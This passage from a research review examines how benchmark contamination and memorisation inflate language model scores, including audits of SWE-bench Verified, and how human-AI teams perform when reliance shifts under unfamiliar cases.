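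The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where it exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. For MMLU, a set of exam questions, the correlation fell as models grew, and was generally clearer in subjects that mostly require knowledge than in those that require reasoning. It was not statistically significant for translation or for GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. One would expect this pattern if models recall facts but work out the answers to maths problems.

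The GSM8K result is weaker than it looks because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the questions. Wang and colleagues define distributional generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, so a model that writes nonsense unrelated to the corpus would count as generalising. The lack of a correlation shows that these phrase counts do not predict the model's probabilities, but it is not evidence that the model can reason.

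Two further experiments go beyond correlation. In one, Wang and colleagues used saved versions of the model from different stages of training to estimate whether training on a given document would have lowered the error on a test question. Documents that contained both phrases of a pair had more influence than documents with only the answer phrase. For the largest model, the influence was greatest on TriviaQA. They sampled only 50 documents per question, a tiny part of the corpus.

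In the other experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions for a task so that their phrases were either common or rare in the training data. OLMo 7B answered 36.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly with the common phrasing and 29.8% with the rare phrasing. On GSM8K, rare phrasing did slightly better, but the largest gain was from 6.3% to 7.9%. With about 1,300 questions, that gain is only about 1.6 standard errors. Each figure also comes from a single rewritten instruction, so the phrasing may have helped for some reason other than its rarity.

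Counts of exact phrases also miss the "mosaic memory" that Gan and colleagues describe, because the near-copies it draws on differ in wording.

### Comparisons by date

A model cannot have memorised a test written after its developers collected the training data. If it does much better on older tests of equal difficulty, those tests probably leaked into its data. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, tested the GPT-3 series and several open models this way. Controlling for difficulty, they found that the models did surprisingly better on datasets released before each model's training data was created than on those released after.

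On classification tasks that could not have leaked into the training data, the models rarely had a statistically significant advantage over a majority baseline, which always gives the most common answer. If 60% of film reviews are positive, for example, this baseline scores 60% by calling every review positive. The finding covers models from 2023 and earlier, so it is weak evidence about what current models can do with an unfamiliar task.

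Whether a model could have seen a test in training depends on when its training data ends, rather than when the model was released, which may be many months later. Further training can add newer text, so a single cut-off date may be misleading. A new test may also consist of old material, such as exam questions that were online for years before someone collected them.

Newer tests are often harder, so it helps to compare models with different cut-off dates on the same questions. Suppose a model whose training data end in 2023 solves 70% of problems from 2022 and 50% of those from 2024, while a model whose training data end in 2025 solves 75% and 73%. Difficulty alone would be unlikely to explain the first model's 20-point gap, because the second model's gap is only 2 points. The second model's 73% might itself reflect memorisation, which only problems from after 2025 could test.

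### Memorisation advantage in code models

Developers of code models often disclose little about their training data. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorisation in 8 open code models by making small changes to the tasks in 19 benchmarks. They assume that such changes make performance collapse on items the model has memorised but decline gradually on items it understands.

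The researchers made five versions of each input, each altered more than the last, by paraphrasing written instructions or giving random names to more of the variables in a program. The model answered each version three times. The model's sensitivity is the largest drop in its average performance from one version to the next. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models each lose 50 points in total. If the largest single drop is 42 points for the first model and 10 for the second, their sensitivities are 0.42 and 0.10.

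| | Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt decline | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gradual decline | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Most models had sensitivities below 0.4 when writing code, but StarCoder reached about 0.8 on the APPS benchmark. Medians were below 0.3 for summarising code and between 0.4 and 0.7 for writing tests. Sensitivities were surprisingly low on two benchmarks that many researchers suspect have leaked. They were 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks, and below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws.

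StarCoder provides a partial check on the method because, according to Djiré and colleagues, its training data included two of the benchmarks, APPS and CodeContest. The model's sensitivity on APPS stood out from its results on the other benchmarks, so the method identified one of the two. Either StarCoder did not memorise CodeContest, or the method failed to detect that it had.

Djiré and colleagues see the low values for Defects4J and CVEFixes as a sign of real generalisation, but they also consider that a model that saw many copies of an item may have learned only to tolerate small changes to it. A low value also means little unless the model does well on the original items, as with the memorisation score for logic puzzles.

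High sensitivity is also ambiguous, and the researchers accept that it may come from gaps in a model's knowledge. They intended to make only changes that a person would ignore. But a variable name such as "total_price" helps a programmer understand what the code does, so replacing it with random letters makes the program harder for people to follow too.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the description and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI selected the 500 in 2024 from 1,699 problems, each reviewed by three experts. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting scores on it, because there were faulty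 tests and models had seen some of the problems.

The finding about faulty tests is unrelated to memorisation. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. At least 82 of the problems (59.4%) had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 49 cases the tests required details that a correct solution does not need, such as a function name that is not in the description. In 26 cases they checked for features missing from the description, and 7 had other faults. The audit covered only problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months.

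To look for memorised problems, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem and its original fix, and allowed it 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and for the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not supplied the details. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, but OpenAI does not report how many.

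Some of the published examples are stronger evidence of memorisation than others. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing, and produced the two lines of the original fix. A good programmer might write much the same from that hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word, which is much harder to explain without memorisation. Running the same test on problems written after the models were trained would show how often guessing succeeds. OpenAI's closest comparison was a run on another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases and no complete fix reproduced verbatim.

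The two faults can combine to inflate scores. One problem's tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description does not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the project had added this parameter around version 4.1. Someone who could only reason from the description would probably fail, so the problem measures memory even though it looks like a test of programming skill.

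OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI reports that the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Better models, exposure to the tasks, or both could explain the rise, and the pass rate alone cannot show which.

### Checks by developers

Developers can compare test items with their own training data, and some now describe these checks when they release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports large gains on many benchmarks and examines whether memorisation could explain them. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an independent summary of the card, Anthropic removes test material from its training data, including images that match test images. Some leakage is inevitable because public benchmarks draw on widely available code, scientific papers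 and exams.

For SWE-bench, a Claude model compared each of Mythos Preview's solutions with the original fix and estimated the probability that Mythos Preview had memorised it. *Section 6*, from the same set of summaries, reports that the improvement remained when Anthropic left out the suspicious solutions, whatever threshold it used for suspicion. Anthropic excluded the MMMU-Pro benchmark entirely because it could not resolve its doubts about contamination.

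This is good evidence that copied fixes do not explain the whole improvement. The check is less suited to detecting partial recall, because a model that remembers only the name "edit_only" can write the rest of the solution itself, and the result may look unlike the original.

Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, so it failed only about 30 of the 500 problems and must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible to pass. It may have remembered what the hidden tests required, or guessed it from knowing how these projects name things. OpenAI's reviewers may also have been too pessimistic. A list of the 82 problems with the model's solution to each would help decide between these explanations.

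### When the training data are secret

STIM needs counts from the training corpus, so nobody outside the company can run it on a model whose training data is secret. Li and colleagues name only two model families with fully open and indexed data, OLMo and Pythia, and the second is too weak for most of their tasks. Outsiders also cannot tell which inputs are rare in secret training data. They can guess from how common a phrase is on the public web, but the developer may have bought, filtered or generated much of the training text.

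Questioning a model can show that its training data included an item, but cannot rule this out. If 15 turns of questioning produce nothing, the model may have no memory of the item, or the questioner may not have found the right prompt. Comparisons by date avoid this problem for material newer than the model if the developer's stated cut-off is correct, which outsiders have to take on trust.

A developer could provide some of the missing information without publishing its data. Outside testers could submit their test items, and the developer could report how many exact and near copies of each item are in its training data. An independent auditor with access to the data would have to confirm the counts, since the developer benefits from low ones. Even correct counts would not show whether the model used the matching text. To find out, the developer would have to retrain the model without that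 text.

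## Experiments with people and AI working together

People who use an AI system rarely know what its training data contained. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from a model has to judge whether her patient resembles the ones it learned from, and often has little evidence beyond the model's record with earlier patients. If those patients were typical and this one is not, a good record may mislead her. The accuracy of the doctor and model together also depends on which diagnoses she accepts, so it cannot be predicted from their separate accuracies alone. Researchers therefore need to test the two as a team, on unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones.

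### Measuring how a team does

A team shows complementary performance if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Overreliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, call these errors overtrust and undertrust.

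Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI. Alone, the person gets 70% right on both familiar and shifted cases, while the AI gets 85% right on familiar cases and 55% on shifted ones. Together they get 80% right on familiar cases and 66% on shifted ones. The table shows how this might happen in 100 cases of each kind.

| | Familiar cases | Shifted cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI's advice right | 85 | 55 |
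| Right advice that the person rejected | 9 | 5 |
| AI's advice wrong | 15 | 45 |
| Wrong advice that the person followed | 11 | 29 |
| Team's answer right | 80 | 66 |

On the familiar cases, the person would have scored 85 by accepting all of the AI's advice, but overruled it 13 times and was wrong to do so nine times. This underreliance made the team score lower than the AI alone. On the shifted cases, the person would have scored 70 by ignoring the AI. If the advice corrected 12 of the person's mistakes but replaced 16 right answers with wrong ones, the team's score is 70 + 12 − 16 = 66, which is lower than the person's alone because of overreliance.

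Yet the person behaved much the same both times, rejecting about a tenth of the right advice and following most of the wrong advice. The main change was that the AI gave wrong advice three times as often on the shifted cases. A team can therefore go from relying too little on an AI to relying too much on it without any change in the person's habits.

An overall average would hide the fact that the team did worse than its better member on both familiar and shifted cases. If half the cases are of each kind, the person and the AI each score 70% alone and the team scores 73%, which counts as complementary performance. Testers should therefore report results for the two kinds of case separately.

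### Advice about defendants and professions

Liu and colleagues cite 13 earlier papers as evidence that AI advice often improves people's decisions on difficult prediction tasks, but that people with AI advice seldom do better than the AI alone. They suspected that the design of the experiments partly explained this. Researchers had usually drawn the test cases at random from the same data as the training cases, which favours the AI and leaves people little to add.

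Their own experiment had three tasks. Two used records of criminal defendants, including age, race and previous arrests or crimes. Participants had to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of their pretrial release (the ICPSR data) or reoffend within two years (the COMPAS data). In the third task, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from a list of five. The AI was a linear classifier. Its training data excluded defendants under 25 (ICPSR) or 26 (COMPAS) and biographies shorter than 281 characters, which were used as the shifted cases.

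For each task, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 crowdworkers and divided them equally among six conditions. Everyone judged ten familiar and ten shifted cases. One group had no help. During a short training phase, the other five saw explanations of how the AI worked. Three of these five groups also saw its prediction for each test case. The table gives the percentage accuracy of people without help and of the AI alone.

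| Task | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, shifted | AI, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms (ICPSR) | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

On familiar cases, the teams did worse than the AI in every condition of every task. They also did worse on shifted biographies, but they roughly matched the AI on shifted defendants, where their small gains in some conditions were not statistically significant. The teams therefore showed no complementary performance, although the gap between team and AI was smaller on shifted cases.

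The gap narrowed in the ICPSR task largely because the AI's accuracy fell by 13 points, while unaided people's fell by five. Guessing would score 50%, so matching an AI that scores 55% is a modest achievement. Liu and colleagues also chose the age limits and the random sample of test cases that made the AI's accuracy drop most, so a typical shift might narrow the gap less.

The researchers had expected people to recognise the AI's mistakes more easily on shifted cases. In the ICPSR task, participants did agree with its wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. But this was also true of the group without help, who never saw the AI's predictions. Their own mistakes coincided with the AI's less often when the defendant was young. Agreement is good evidence of reliance only if the tester also knows what the person would have answered without advice.

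With biographies, participants agreed with the AI slightly more often on shifted cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that a very short text leaves people unsure, so they rely on the AI. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) report in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that Chiang and Yin (2021) similarly found that people relied more on a model when cases were out-of-distribution, where it was less accurate. An unfamiliar case can make a person less confident and the AI less reliable, so people may defer to the AI more when it is more likely to be wrong.

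Making the explanations interactive did not solve the problem. Some participants could change a defendant's age or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed. In the two tasks about defendants, these participants were more likely to call the AI's help useful, but their decisions were no more accurate. In the ICPSR task, the group that had interactive explanations throughout also agreed most often with wrong predictions. A tester who relied on usefulness ratings would therefore have recommended a feature that did not improve accuracy.

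Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bansal and colleagues as the main exception to the general pattern. Its teams did better than the AI at judging whether reviews were positive and at answering questions from a law school admission test. People and AI had similar ability on these tasks. People were right on about 82% of beer reviews and the AI on 84%, while on the law questions people were right about 58% of the time and the AI 65%. Similar ability seems to help because each member is right often enough to contribute. But it is not enough, since people and AI were about as close in the ICPSR task and the teams there gained nothing.

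### Deciding in advance when to trust the AI

Nobody can check an AI's advice on every comment posted to a large website, so Lai and colleagues tested conditional delegation, in which people decide beforehand which kinds of cases the AI may act on. Participants acted as moderators and wrote lists of keywords. The system reported a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the AI judged it toxic.

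This can work better than keywords alone. Trusting the AI when a comment contained "you" worked well on comments from Wikipedia, because the model was good at telling a personal attack from an ordinary use of the word. A rule that simply reported every comment containing "you" would be useless.

The model had trained on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments. Half of the 240 crowdworkers wrote rules for other Wikipedia comments, and half wrote rules for Reddit comments, where the model was much weaker. In each half, a quarter of the participants wrote ordinary keyword rules without AI. The rest could see the model's decisions, and some could also see the words behind each decision or a list of the words the model relied on most. The main measure was precision, the share of reported comments that were toxic.

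On both sites, delegation gave higher precision than the model alone. On Wikipedia it also beat the ordinary keyword rules, so Lai and colleagues count this as complementary performance. On Reddit it did not, and participants who saw a list of the words most important to the model's predictions even wrote rules with lower combined precision than those who worked without AI.

A common swear word seems to explain part of this. It is a reliable sign of abuse on Wikipedia, but Reddit users often write it in harmless comments. Among participants working on Reddit, 59% of those who saw the list chose this word for a rule, but it was not among the ten most popular choices of those without AI. The model had overgeneralised a pattern from Wikipedia, and its explanations led people to do the same.

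The shift had opposite effects in the two experiments. In the experiment with defendants, people made every decision, so when the AI got worse, the team's performance fell less than the AI's. Under conditional delegation, the AI still decides within the limits people set, and the team loses its advantage when the model is poor. The favourable result on Wikipedia is also limited, because precision does not count toxic comments that contain none of the keywords, and the model working alone may catch more of those.

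### Guessing what a model can do from one answer

People who wrote moderation rules could first look through many of the model's decisions, but someone who decides what to use a chatbot for after trying a question or two has less evidence. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from so little evidence.

Vafa and colleagues asked participants in an online survey to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The 18,972 judgements cover 79 tasks from two collections, MMLU (exam questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (tasks chosen for being hard for language models). For most random pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other, so the researchers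 trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. BERT's predictions suggest that people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (an average probability of 46%) than after a right one (32%).

People can be badly wrong when they infer from one correct answer that a model will answer another question correctly. After seeing Llama-2 70B calculate an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. The model also kept track of players who swapped positions in a football match, then failed on a nearly identical question.

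Vafa and colleagues show that such mistakes can reverse the ranking of two models. A model's accuracy in use is

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,c(x,f),$$

where $h(x\mid f)$ is the share of the questions put to model $f$ that are question $x$, and $c(x,f)$ is 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. On an ordinary benchmark, every model gets the same questions, so a model that can answer everything its rival can, and more, never scores lower. In use, the choice of questions depends on the model.

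In their example, one model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users of the weaker model notice its limits and give it only arithmetic, so all its answers are right. Users of the stronger model conclude that it can do any mathematics. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers are wrong.

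To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations, as predicted by BERT, with the answers of eight language models. Let $b$ be the person's confidence that an answer will be right, and let $y$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each case earns

$$y\,b+\alpha(1-y)(1-b),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\tau}{1-\tau},$$

for a cautious user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\tau$. The weight $\alpha$ equals the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for wrong answers in tests that let a model decline. The total is then divided by the maximum possible, so that scores run from 0 to 1.

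| Confidence the user requires | GPT-4 | Llama-2 70B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, was worst at 50% and best at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. A likely reason is that a strong model usually gets the first question right, which raises people's expectations for the next one.

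The figures support a weaker conclusion than this. At the 99% threshold, $\alpha$ is 99, so the score is almost entirely the average doubt, $1-b$, on questions that the model gets wrong. Suppose one model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong and people's average confidence on those is 61%, while another gets only 200 wrong and their confidence is 62%. The second model would mislead its users far less often, but it scores about 0.38 and the first scores about 0.39, because dividing by the maximum removes the benefit of making fewer errors.

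All eight scores at that threshold also lie between 0.379 and 0.392, come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and are reported without margins of error. Nobody in the study used a model, and each judgement followed a single answer. The calculus example proves that a better model can do worse in use. The survey adds good evidence that people misjudge what models can do, but it does not establish that GPT-4's users were worse off than Alpaca's.

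### Letting a system assign the cases

If people are poor judges of when to trust an AI, a system might make that choice for them. In learning to defer, a program called a router sends each case either to the AI or to a person, who decides alone. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to choices of action, such as which price to offer a customer. Company records show how customers responded to the prices they were offered, but not how they would have responded to other prices. The router learns from such records whether the person or the AI is likely to get the better result, after subtracting the cost of the person's time. Training the AI and the router together lets the AI specialise in cases that people find difficult.

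In one experiment, five people had labelled passages from biomedical journals, and each correct label earned a reward. The table shows total rewards for different costs per human decision.

| Cost per human decision | People alone | AI alone | Router and AI trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250.3 | 231.2 | 250.3 |
| 0.05 | 235.3 | 231.2 | 237.5 |
| 0.10 | 220.3 | 231.2 | 239.7 |

When human time had no cost, the team only matched the people. At higher costs it did better because it saved their time, so a test of accuracy alone would have shown no complementary performance.

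The router learns from the same records as the AI, so under distribution shift both are least reliable on unfamiliar cases. Gao and colleagues add a detector that compares each new case with the training data and sends it to a person if it looks too different, whatever the router would have done. They report that their extensions for difficult settings, including this one, made the team's performance more robust.

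In the invented example above, a perfect detector would give the familiar cases to the AI, which scores 85% on them, and the shifted cases to the person, who scores 70%. With equal numbers of each, the average would be 77.5%, compared with 73% for the person who received advice. The gain depends on the person being better than the AI at unfamiliar cases. Gao and colleagues expect this because people often adapt well to new situations, but the results from the crowdworkers who judged defendants and biographies give little support for it. Sending them the short biographies would have lowered accuracy from 77% to 68%, and sending them the young defendants would have changed it by less than two points in either direction.

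Gao and colleagues partly allow for this. Once some results from actual use are available, their method can adjust how unusual a case must be before it is sent to a person. But the detector looks only at the inputs, so it would miss a change in which answers are right.

When people and AI work together, the people can change as well as the data. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a method in which a person and an AI together produce a short list of possible answers, meant to contain the right one at a target rate. The paper tests the method on a stream of cases in which either the data become noisier or the person's strategy changes. A fixed procedure drifted away from the target rate and did not recover, while one that kept updating stayed close to it. Updating requires learning the right answers soon enough to use them. A court predicting whether a defendant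 will reoffend within two years may have to wait that long to find out.

### Whether research has caught up

Ilievski and colleagues note that there is little research on how well human-AI teams generalise. They also cite results showing that in many fields teams do worse than the best AI model or the best person alone. This is consistent with how teams performed when judging familiar defendants and biographies.

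Newer work has narrowed the gap without closing it. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) combines human and AI predictions using the formula

$$\hat\theta=\beta_0+\beta_1\phi_H+\beta_2\phi_{AI},$$

where $\phi_H$ is the human prediction, $\phi_{AI}$ is the AI's, and the weights $\beta$ come from past data. To test generalisation, the paper fits the weights on every topic but one and applies them to the topic left out. For some topics this did little or no harm. For a set of forecasting questions about prices, weights from the other topics even worked better than weights from the price questions themselves, perhaps because there were more data to fit them on.

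For other topics, a loss of accuracy sometimes came with a large change in how closely human and AI predictions were correlated. This matters because an AI that repeats what people already think adds nothing, however accurate it is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* concludes that the relationship between human and AI predictions can change with the topic in ways that are hard to anticipate. But a formula combined the predictions, so this test does not show whether people would know when to trust the AI on a new topic.

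*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studies people's choices when they answer questions together with a computer. It reports that people missed opportunities to benefit from the AI in 3.9% of cases and were misled in 1.7%, and it cites a systematic review that also found underreliance to be the more common error. These rates depend heavily on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 95% of the time, there are 19 chances to reject good advice for every chance to follow bad advice. People could then make more errors of underreliance while still accepting most of the AI's wrong answers. If a distribution shift made the AI less accurate, the same people would mostly make errors of overreliance.

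Ilievski and colleagues' observation therefore still seems broadly right. The experiments above in which people worked on both familiar and shifted data date from 2021 and 2022 and used classifiers far simpler than current language models. It is uncertain how far their results apply to a system that can answer follow-up questions and give fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

### Errors of recall and errors of rule

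The experiments by Liu and colleagues and Lai and colleagues do not separate cases where the AI recalled a fact wrongly from cases where it misapplied a rule. Their classifiers sorted defendants, biographies and comments, and answered no factual questions. The survey by Vafa and colleagues includes both kinds of question but does not score them separately. One of its examples shows why separate scores would be useful. Llama-2 70B correctly stated what the philosopher David Hume thought morality was based on. People took this recall as evidence of judgement and became more confident that the model could tell which of two actions was clearly wrong, but it could not.

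The two kinds of error also need different checks. A nurse who receives a dose calculated by an AI can redo the multiplication, but has to know the drug or look it up to tell whether the dose per kilogram is right. An experiment could give nurses AI advice with one of these errors planted in it, for patients of ordinary and unusual weight, and record each nurse's answer before and after seeing the advice. If the nurses caught most of the wrong multiplications but few of the wrong doses per kilogram, showing them the source of the dose per kilogram would help more than showing them more of the AI's working.
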